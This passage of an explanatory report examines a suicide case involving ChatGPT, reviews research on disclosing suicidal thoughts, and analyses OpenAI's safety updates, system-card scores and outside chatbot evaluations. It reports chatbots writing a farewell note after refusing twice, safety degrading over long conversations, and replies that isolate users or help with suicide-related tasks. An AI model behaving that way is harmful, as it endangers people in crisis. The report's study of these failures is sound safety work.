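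Reiley has cited both fear of hospitalization and shame to explain her daughter's silence, and research does not settle which is usually stronger. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever thought about suicide. The most common category of reasons for concealment was "negative internal experiences," at 35.6%, which puts feelings ahead of practical fears. The share who had ever hidden such thoughts from a doctor or other clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

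Family and friends often don't know either. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, pooled 94 studies with more than a million participants. Fewer than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior had told anybody, according to one of the researchers in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*. The estimate was 38% for those whose thoughts or behavior occurred in the past month. In studies of people who had died by suicide, close to 60% had no documented sign of having told anyone.

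In *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024) found that 75.6% of 1,074 American adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone, a much higher share than the 38%. Part of the gap probably arises because people asked about their whole lives have had years to tell someone.

Even by the most optimistic of these figures, about a quarter of people never tell anyone. Such silence was common among American patients before ChatGPT existed, and Rottenberg had the usual reasons for it, so her silence toward her therapist is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed her behavior.

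### Whether people tell a machine more

People seem more willing to report suicidal thoughts to a device than to a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who had reported such thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so some of these people may have answered truthfully both times, but a change that large within a day suggests that many concealed their thoughts on the phone.

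People may confide in a chatbot more because it cannot act on what they say than because it is not human. *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent* compared what patients told clinicians with what they told research assistants, and found that 10.4% disclosed to the assistants and 5.6% to the clinicians. A research assistant is as human as a doctor but has less power over what happens to the patient next, and ChatGPT in 2024 had none. Reiley made the same point to Hepburn when she said that many people use chatbots because a chatbot cannot "rat them out."

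An app that records an answer is very different from a chatbot that replies with sympathy. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on chatbots. It surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support in the past year. About half (51.5%) had experienced suicidal thoughts in that year, and 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so most, like Rottenberg, already had professional care.

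When asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry someone, and 53.0% feared judgment or misunderstanding. Far fewer, 30.7%, cited cost. Another 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them had a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have had nobody to look after him if the participant went into the hospital. Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so many of those who did not want to burden anyone did have someone. A 22-year-old woman quoted in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* said she vented to ChatGPT when she was suicidal and could not talk to anyone in her life "without worrying them."

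Rottenberg's November message about what her death would do to her family fits this pattern well. The survey cannot show that participants told AI more than they told people, because the researchers asked about reasons and did not compare what participants told each.

### Whether a chatbot replaces people or leads to them

Reiley's claim depends most on what happens after someone confides in a chatbot. The best-controlled evidence is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to daily personal topics, daily impersonal topics or a free choice of subject. Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness,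 scored from 1 to 4, and contact with family, friends and others, scored from 0 to 5.

Over the four weeks, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly (a coefficient of −0.02 for each). Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the season had caused both changes. After adjustment for their earlier scores, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier (a difference of 0.03 in score for each additional unit of daily use), socialized less (−0.05) and were more emotionally dependent on it (0.10).

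That result is weaker support for Reiley than it looks, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants choose how much they used ChatGPT. Someone having a bad month may see friends less and also talk to ChatGPT longer, and adjusting for how lonely that person was at the start does not rule that out.

The comparison between conversation topics is the randomized test closest to confiding. Participants assigned to personal conversations ended the study slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subject, by 0.03 points on the four-point scale (p = 0.02), but less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.06 points. Among people who socialized little at the start, personal conversations were associated with a small further drop in social contact (−0.04). The paper contains dozens of such comparisons, so chance alone could produce a few results of this strength.

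The trial also differed greatly from Rottenberg's situation. The researchers did not recruit people in crisis, and a typical personal topic was what the participant felt most grateful for. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, whereas Reiley came to believe that her daughter had spent hours using ChatGPT. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an October 2025 survey of 1,805 American adults under 50, 5.5% regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with AI, so such use is not especially rare. None of the trial's four main outcomes measured whether participants had told another person about a problem.

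Users' accounts are more favorable to chatbots. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written testimony from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, during a mental health crisis. Afterward, 38% turned to another person, 20% to a professional for care and 18% to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to phone their regular therapist in the morning.

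Nobody in the study reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent found the repeated referrals frustrating and went to sleep.

These accounts show that confiding in a chatbot can come before confiding in a person, but not how often it does. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit whose readers are already looking for help, and asked each respondent for their most memorable experience. Only four respondents described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. The survey had no comparison group, so the 38% might have reached a person anyway, and it could not include anyone who had died.

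Varadarajan and colleagues found signs of both patterns. Of the 107 participants who considered it very or extremely important to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 65 said AI helped them do so often or almost every time. One participant said AI had not replaced human support. Another had trouble stopping and linked this to having pushed people away to avoid burdening them. In the sample, 16.3% used AI as their only support, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The researchers say they cannot tell whether AI had displaced other support or filled a gap.

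Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits from AI as other participants but more reliance on it (0.47 standard deviations). They also reported more harmful behavior by the chatbot, such as discouraging them from talking to others or normalizing something dangerous (0.57 standard deviations). People who are more unwell may rely more on whatever is available, so the chatbot may not have caused their greater reliance.

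In the survey, participants whose chatbot acted like a human therapist were more likely to use AI as a substitute for human support (a correlation of 0.30), and those whose chatbot promised confidentiality tended to rely on it more (0.28). Rottenberg asked for both in her prompt for Harry. The correlations are modest, and the causation may run the other way, since a person who has already given up on talking to people has more reason to ask a chatbot to act as a therapist.

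Participants had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted when a chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support, which ChatGPT also gave Rottenberg, had no detectable association with contacting anyone.

Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that confiding in a chatbot could reduce human contact even if the chatbot gives no bad advice. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people underestimated how willing others were to help them and overestimated the inconvenience. Someone who turns to a chatbot every bad night has fewer chances to discover this, so the fear of being a burden persists. Aisha Holder, a psychologist who counsels students at Columbia University, makes a similar argument in Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist* (2026), saying that people grow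 by letting others care for them. Varadarajan and colleagues' hypothesis is a plausible account of what Reiley fears, but they did not test it.

Before chatbots, researchers asked a similar question about the internet and got conflicting answers. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* found that British mental health patients who had gone online about suicide were more likely than other patients to have told someone about their suicidal thoughts, most often a professional. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually open. Two earlier studies found that young people who went online for help were less likely to disclose their problems or seek treatment offline.

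### Testing the counterfactual

None of these studies shows that confiding in a chatbot makes people confide less in one another, and Rottenberg's log cannot show it either, because the messages would be the same in each of several possible cases. Perhaps talking to Harry relieved her enough to get through each week without telling her parents. Perhaps she would have told no one before December anyway, and ChatGPT at least kept advising her to reach out. Or writing to Harry about being suicidal in November may have made it easier to talk about it in December. It is also uncertain that telling people sooner would have saved her, since her parents learned in December that she had been suicidal and she still died.

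A trial could estimate the effect for people in general. Researchers could not ethically leave suicidal people to rely on a chatbot alone. But they could recruit people who already confide in one, arrange crisis care for all of them, and help a randomly chosen half to stop for a month. They would then ask everyone whether they had told another person about their suicidal thoughts. Suppose that 50% of those who stopped had told someone, against 40% of those who carried on. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group. (The percentages are invented.)

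Deaths would be far harder to study. Blanchard estimates from annual figures that around 0.4% of people with suicidal thoughts die by suicide. A study would need roughly 12,000 people in each group to detect even a halving of that rate over a year.

A smaller change would be easier to test. Researchers could compare a chatbot that recommends professional help and a hotline, as ChatGPT did, with one that asks which friend or relative the user trusts and helps write a first message to that person. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some reason to expect the second version to do better.

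Researchers could also follow people for months, with permission to read their chats, and ask them weekly whom they had talked to. They could then see whether someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is more or less likely than usual to tell a person in the following days. This would compare people with themselves, so lasting traits such as shyness could not explain the result, although a worsening illness could. The study would require dated messages, which Rottenberg's log does not have.

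## OpenAI explains its safeguards and retrains the model, August to October 2025

On August 26, 2025, eight days after Reiley's essay appeared, OpenAI described on its website how ChatGPT was supposed to respond to people in crisis and where it had failed. It had planned to publish the post after its next major update, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises weighed heavily on it. The post did not name Rottenberg or anyone else, and it addressed such cases in general rather than replying to her mother.

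### The safeguards and their two weaknesses

The main layers were safety training, referral to hotlines, and classifiers that block replies, all of which ChatGPT already had in some form while Rottenberg was using it. OpenAI added that blocking was stricter for minors and logged-out users, and that ChatGPT suggested a break during very long sessions. It also said that GPT-5, which had become the default model that month, gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give a partial or general answer where details could be dangerous, rather than only answer in full or refuse.

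With layers, a bad reply reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier then misses it. To use invented numbers, if the model fails once in 100 replies and the classifier misses one failure in five, the user sees a bad reply once in 500. This calculation is right only if the two layers fail for unrelated reasons, but the classifier may also miss a crisis that the model fails to detect.

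OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

OpenAI did not say why this happens. After a few hundred messages, most of the text a model works from is the earlier conversation, including its own replies, and models tend to continue in the same manner. Developers probably also train and test models on far more short conversations than very long ones, so safe behavior may be weakest in very long conversations.

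Length would be a problem even without degradation. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that every reply in a conversation about suicide has a 99% chance of being acceptable, regardless of the others. The chance that all of them are acceptable is 90% after 10 replies (0.99¹⁰) but only 37% after 100. If the chance for each reply falls to 97% after the first 50, the chance that all 100 are acceptable is 13%. Someone who confides in a chatbot for months is therefore much more likely to get at least one bad reply than someone who asks once.

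The other weakness was that ChatGPT had sometimes shown users content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had rated the content as less severe than it was. A classifier scores a text, and the software acts when the score passes a threshold. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

Lower thresholds catch more real cases but also produce more false alarms, which can outnumber the correct ones because so few messages concern suicide. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in a million. A hypothetical classifier that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise 400 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If a lower threshold raised those rates to 95% and 0.5%, there would be 475 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Showing a hotline number to someone who is writing a novel does little harm, but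 alerting a relative by mistake does much more.

Either weakness could explain the note that, according to NPR, ChatGPT wrote for Rottenberg after refusing twice, but not its replies in the fall of 2024. Its six-step answer to her first published message about suicidal thoughts was roughly what OpenAI says ChatGPT should give. The failures OpenAI acknowledged did not include Reiley's main objections, which were that ChatGPT never assessed her daughter's risk and that no other person learned of it.

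Some of OpenAI's plans came closer to Reiley's concerns. The company wanted to connect people with licensed therapists before they reached a crisis, perhaps through a network within ChatGPT. It was also exploring one-click messages to friends or relatives, with suggested wording to help start the conversation. It was researching how to make the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another. It returned to this problem in 2026 with safety summaries.

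### How OpenAI made the October update

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a retrained version of GPT-5 on October 3. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, explains how the company retrained the model. The work covered self-harm and suicide, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on AI.

For each area, OpenAI first mapped how a conversation could do harm. It also wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, that lists the features of a sensitive conversation and describes what the model should and should not do in it. The company used tests, real conversations and user research to find where the existing model fell short, and had outside mental health experts review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then trained the model further, changed some ChatGPT features, and measured again.

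The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them wrote ideal replies to messages about mental health, analyzed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, or gave general advice. Developers can train a model on ideal replies and ratings, but OpenAI does not say how much of the clinicians' material went into training and how much into testing.

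OpenAI also revised the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The revision makes it more explicit that models should support users' relationships with other people and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

The changes to ChatGPT included more hotlines, reminders to take breaks, and routing, which moves sensitive conversations from other models to a safer one. Routing can help only if the software detects that a conversation is sensitive. Detection presumably depends on a classifier, so routing could fail in the cases that OpenAI's classifiers underrated.

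OpenAI published two examples of improved replies, neither about suicide. In one, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace it, and asks what makes talking to a chatbot feel easier. In Rottenberg's published exchanges, Harry never asks a question like that, even after she wrote that she had told nobody else about her suicidal thoughts.

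The other example is a long reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It gives five numbered exercises and a bulleted list of people to talk to, mentions 988, and ends by asking what feels most frightening and inviting the user to keep talking. Clinicians may well have good reasons for each part, since the user is in distress and the conversation could be their only contact with anyone then. But the retrained model still used the bullet points that Reiley blames for making the advice easy to ignore, and still closed by offering more of its own support.

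### What the October figures measure

OpenAI estimated that in a given week, around 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The share over a year must be higher unless the same people have such conversations week after week.

The estimate leaves out people who have suicidal thoughts but do not mention a plan or intent. Rottenberg's message about intermittent thoughts might not have counted, while her message about ending her life after Thanksgiving almost certainly would have. The 0.05% of messages is a broader measure that includes implicit signs and ideation without intent, so dividing one figure by the other would not give the number of messages per person. OpenAI warned that both figures could change significantly as its methods improve. It compared detecting such cases to testing for a rare disease,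 where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI reported results from more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that 91% of the new model's replies complied with the taxonomy, compared with 77% for the version of GPT-5 released on August 15, so failures fell by about 61%. In real conversations on these subjects, OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in replies that did not fully comply, but it gave no starting rate, so the number of people who still got such replies is unknown.

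Clinicians found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o (n=630). GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in 2024, so it is probably the closest match to what Rottenberg used. The 630 appear to be replies, because the sample sizes for the three areas add up to the 1,800 or so replies the clinicians reviewed.

The precision of the 52% figure depends on the underlying rates, which OpenAI did not publish. Suppose, hypothetically, that each model wrote half of the 630 replies and that GPT-4o gave undesired answers 40% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the reduction would then run from roughly 38% to 63%. With a hypothetical rate of 10%, it would run from about 13% to 73%. In either case the new model would probably be better, but at the 10% rate the improvement could be quite small.

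The clinicians' result is also less favorable than the automated one. In August OpenAI had described GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that was also true for suicide, a model with 61% fewer failures than the August version should have had at least 61% fewer than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found 52% fewer. The gap may mean little, because the clinicians judged different conversations and the samples are not large, but it is a reason to put less weight on the automated score.

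Clinicians did not always agree with one another. Across the three areas, they reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Take an observed agreement of 74%. If clinicians judge half of all replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement and kappa is 0.48. If they judge only a fifth of replies undesirable, chance would produce 68%, and kappa is 0.19. OpenAI published neither kappa nor the share of replies that clinicians rejected.

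Clinicians disagree on about a quarter of replies, so there is no single standard of good care for grading the model. The 91% measures how often the model met OpenAI's own standard, as judged by an automated grader. Outside experts helped shape that standard, but OpenAI chose the final wording, trained the model to follow it and then reported how well the model did. This is a reasonable way to test whether the training worked, but it cannot reveal a fault in the standard itself, such as too little weight on asking about a suicide plan.

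OpenAI picked difficult cases and stresses that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so a 9% failure rate does not mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply. This selection can also make progress look larger than it is. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails at random on a tenth of conversations. On a test built only from the first model's failures, the first model would score zero and the second about 90%. OpenAI's tests were not that extreme, but it built them around cases in which its existing models were falling short, so some of the improvement may come from this selection.

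OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations, an area where it had admitted weakness in August. It did not say how long the conversations were. The accompanying chart covers requests for instructions on self-harm or suicide. Refusing such requests is vital, but a model that always refused them could still fail to return to a date the user had mentioned three weeks earlier.

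OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that replies falling short of its taxonomy for emotional reliance had dropped by about 80%. This work is relevant to Reiley's fear that ChatGPT isolated her daughter. But the taxonomy covers signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, and Reiley describes her daughter's relationship with Harry as practical. Someone who asks for help with a résumé, a morning routine and suicidal thoughts may not show those signs.

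In October, OpenAI did not report what happened to users afterward, such as whether they called a hotline, told a relative, felt better or harmed themselves. A compliant reply may not change anything. ChatGPT's six-step answer to Rottenberg would probably have scored fairly well, but no one has found that it had any effect.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more scores. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests. Each score is the share of replies that a language model judged free of content forbidden by OpenAI's policies. The 91% is a different measure, because it required replies to comply with the desired behavior. In November, when OpenAI released the next model, it published new scores for the August and October versions in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

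| Test | August model to October model, as published in October | The same two models, as published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to self-harm | 0.874 to 0.933 | 0.893 to 0.893 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 to 0.890 | 0.858 to 0.943 |

The November figures no longer show an improvement on intent, but the improvement on instructions is the same size as before. OpenAI did not explain the difference. It may have changed the conversations or the grader, which it says can happen between cards. The October update therefore seems to have made the model better at withholding dangerous information. There is weaker evidence that the model also became better at responding to people who say they intend to hurt themselves, mainly from the clinicians' ratings and OpenAI's estimate from real use.

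### Self-harm scores in later system cards

According to the November card, these tests are typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, and the new model has to write the next reply. GPT-5.1 Instant, which usually answers without reasoning at length, scored 0.909 on intent and 0.950 on instructions, both slightly above the October model. In a small trial with real users, OpenAI saw no clear change in replies about suicide.

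OpenAI changed its test method in March 2026 with the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*. In the new test, a simulated user talks to the model over many turns and reacts to its replies, trying to draw out a bad one. The score is the share of all the model's replies that comply with policy, whereas the older test judged only the last reply. The new test is closer to how people use ChatGPT, and it can catch a model whose replies gradually get worse during a conversation. However, its scores cannot be compared with those from October 2025. OpenAI also kept the older type of test, but now reports a single self-harm score instead of separate scores for intent and instructions.

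OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Instant in both tests, but said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm during trials with users. GPT-5.5 Instant followed two months later, and OpenAI described it that spring as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.913 for it in the simulated chats, against 0.924 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.976 for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's description of the new model as largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant is fair, but the share of replies that broke the rules had risen from 2.4% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 8.7% with GPT-5.5 Instant.

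The models that reason at length before answering changed in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares seven of them on both tests. Sol is the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and Terra and Luna are cheaper versions.

| Model | Last reply in a difficult conversation | All replies in simulated long chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.926 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.961 | 0.955 |
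| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.917 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.945 | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.962 | 0.947 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.954 | 0.905 |

Scores rose until GPT-5.4 and then fell. In the simulated chats, 14.4% of Sol's replies broke OpenAI's self-harm policy, about six times the share for GPT-5.4. Sol did much better on the older test, so it seems to have trouble with conversations that develop over many turns, where OpenAI had admitted a weakness in August 2025. OpenAI does not discuss the drop in the card or give margins of error for these scores. It runs its standard tests without the classifiers and other safeguards used in ChatGPT, so users should see fewer bad replies than the table suggests.

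When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 0.959 for the model on the older test, but by July the score was 0.917. The scores of the three earlier models in the table were the same both times. OpenAI may have changed GPT-5.5 after its release and kept the test the same, or it may have copied the three models' earlier scores.

OpenAI has also tried to estimate how models behave in ordinary use. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took past conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, stripped of identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last reply in each. It then labeled the replies automatically, classifying 99.9973% of the new ones as within the self-harm policy, compared with 99.9964% of the older model's.

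These percentages look nearly perfect partly because most of the conversations have nothing to do with suicide. GPT-5.4's result is 2.7 violations in 100,000 replies. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, as OpenAI estimated in October, only about 50 of those replies would call for the safeguard, and 2.7 failures among 50 is a failure rate of about 5%. This calculation is crude, because it combines figures from different models and months and assumes that every violation occurred in reply to someone at risk, but it suggests that the rate for suicidal users could be many times higher than the rate for all users.

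In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had improved on Sol in the simulated self-harm chats. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again advises against comparing scores from different cards. Sol had the lowest score of the seven models in July, so Astra could be better than Sol and still be worse than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm in which the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. It reports significant gains there too. This test is closer to the problem ChatGPT would have faced if Rottenberg presented her note as an ordinary letter.

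## Outside tests of how chatbots answer suicidal users, August 2025 to late 2026

Since 2025, outside researchers have run tests in addition to OpenAI's, at first with single questions and later with long simulated conversations. Their results suggest that leading chatbots now rarely encourage suicide. In most of the remaining failures, the chatbot doesn't ask how much danger the user is in, misses an indirect sign of risk, or helps with a task such as writing a farewell note.

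### Single questions to older models

On August 26, 2025, the day OpenAI published its outline of ChatGPT's safeguards, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a study led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots might give harmful information to people asking high-risk questions about suicide, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of 30 questions, from requests for general statistics to requests for specific methods.

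The researchers asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies in all. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such studies, reports that ChatGPT and Claude answered the very-low-risk questions directly every time. All three chatbots regularly refused the six riskiest questions and usually pointed to professionals, friends or a hotline, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time to high-risk questions, which ranked below those six.

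One of the medium-risk questions came from someone who was having suicidal thoughts and wanted advice, which is very close to Rottenberg's first published message on the subject. A direct answer to that question is not obviously worse than a refusal. It depends on what the answer contains, which a count of direct answers does not measure. The 100 repetitions show how consistently a chatbot handles a given question, but the study had only 30 questions, each asked without any conversation before it.

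*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), by Jared Moore, Declan Grabb and colleagues on a Stanford University-led team, examined chatbots as therapists, the role Rottenberg gave Harry. DHInsights' *AI chatbots fail key safety tests in mental-health study* (2025) reports that the team found chatbots mishandling suicidal cues and other symptoms, and concluded that models such as GPT-4o were unsafe for clinical use.

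Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so neither study shows how chatbots respond to users today. The studies are more useful as evidence about the period when Rottenberg was using ChatGPT.

### How researchers build a simulated conversation

Researchers cannot ethically send suicidal people to an untested chatbot, and hiring actors to play them is slow and expensive. Most newer tests therefore use one language model to simulate the user and another to grade the chatbot. A well-documented example is VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), which staff at Spring Health, a mental health care company, developed with clinicians and suicide prevention experts.

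*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 100 personas, each with an age, a history of suicidal thoughts, a level of isolation, recent triggers and a tendency to be open or guarded. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk, and ten at no risk as a control group. A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. In early versions, the personas wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team then told the model to match each persona's way of writing and to end the conversation once the chatbot had nothing more to offer.

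A second model, the judge, grades each conversation using a rubric, which lists what counts as a good or bad answer. The VERA-MH rubric covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. For each criterion, the judge works through a series of mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with the most serious, and stops at the first failure. The result is "best practice," "suboptimal but low potential for harm" or "high potential for harm," unless the user showed no sign of risk. Developers can see which question produced a bad rating, which is more useful than a single score.

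In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians graded 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without knowing which chatbot was in each one. Three clinicians graded each conversation on all five dimensions of a rubric. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure how consistently the clinicians applied the rubric.

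Three clinicians each rated 90 conversations on five dimensions, which gives 1,350 pairs of ratings when each clinician is compared with the other two. The ratings differed in 229 pairs, or 17%. Given how often the clinicians used each rating, two ratings picked at random would differ about 72% of the time. Alpha is therefore roughly 1 − 0.17/0.72, or 0.76, close to the published 0.77. Researchers usually treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

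When the clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm." The judge model agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict slightly more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.81). But it missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' ratings of potential harm, depending on which model served as judge.

The most common serious failure was not properly establishing whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The judge found this failure in half of the 90 conversations, and its ratings on this point were, if anything, a little more lenient than the clinicians'. In 23% of the conversations, the chatbot neither gave mental health resources nor encouraged the user to seek support from someone they trusted. Only two conversations included information about possible methods, so a test that looked only for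 dangerous content would have passed nearly all of these chatbots.

Spring Health employed both the researchers and the graders, so the results need independent confirmation. Clinicians found the simulated users' symptoms mostly realistic but their writing style only somewhat so. Their ratings of how open the users seemed matched the users' instructions only 36.5% of the time, which is a problem because the test was meant to include people who hide what they feel.

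Belli and colleagues later ran the larger version on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They published a grid of ratings for each model instead of a total score. The grid makes the models harder to rank, but it prevents a warm tone from making up for failing to ask about safety.

### Tests of the models of 2026

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, published the largest test on August 31, 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. The simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and many were designed to be difficult. Automated judges scored 14 behaviors that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats, but not the chats themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic.

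Transluce found almost no instances of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. The newer models connected users with human support more often than older ones such as GPT-4o. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user, and they occasionally helped with farewell notes. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting distress in such requests "and they'll still help with the task" (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, 2026).

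Rottenberg's note is an early example of the same problem. Eighteen months after her death, developers had made it much rarer for a chatbot to encourage suicide outright, but had not fully fixed the failure closest to the one in her case. Axios also reports that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge someone to seek support and then supply what they asked for. A grader who checks only for a hotline number would pass such a reply.

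Transluce also compared the models developers use through a programming interface (API) with the apps most people use. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. OpenAI's self-harm scores come from tests without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and this finding makes it less likely that users see noticeably better replies than those scores suggest.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the apps directly in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. The researchers, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety organization FAR.AI, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with four general-purpose chatbots and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. On Character.AI, where users create characters to talk to, they used a best friend, a bully and a therapist. They simulated six users, from teenagers to an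 elderly widow, each in one version with suicidal thoughts and another with an explicit plan.

GPT-5.4 judged every reply and flagged any of nine harmful behaviors, including validating harmful beliefs, drawing the user away from other people and replacing professional care.

| Product | Conversations with five or more red flags |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
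| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 could be, because each had only 120 conversations. Calling a character a therapist did not make its answers safer. The researchers tested the general-purpose chatbots in their default mode, so the table does not show how GPT-5.5 would behave if a user pasted in a persona prompt like Rottenberg's.

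Liao and colleagues describe the flags against Claude and GPT-5.5 as isolated miscalibrations. That seems generous, because when these chatbots went wrong, they usually did so more than once. GPT-5.5 received at least one flag in 48.3% of its conversations and averaged 2.1 flags across all of them, so its flagged conversations averaged more than four. Claude's flagged conversations averaged three.

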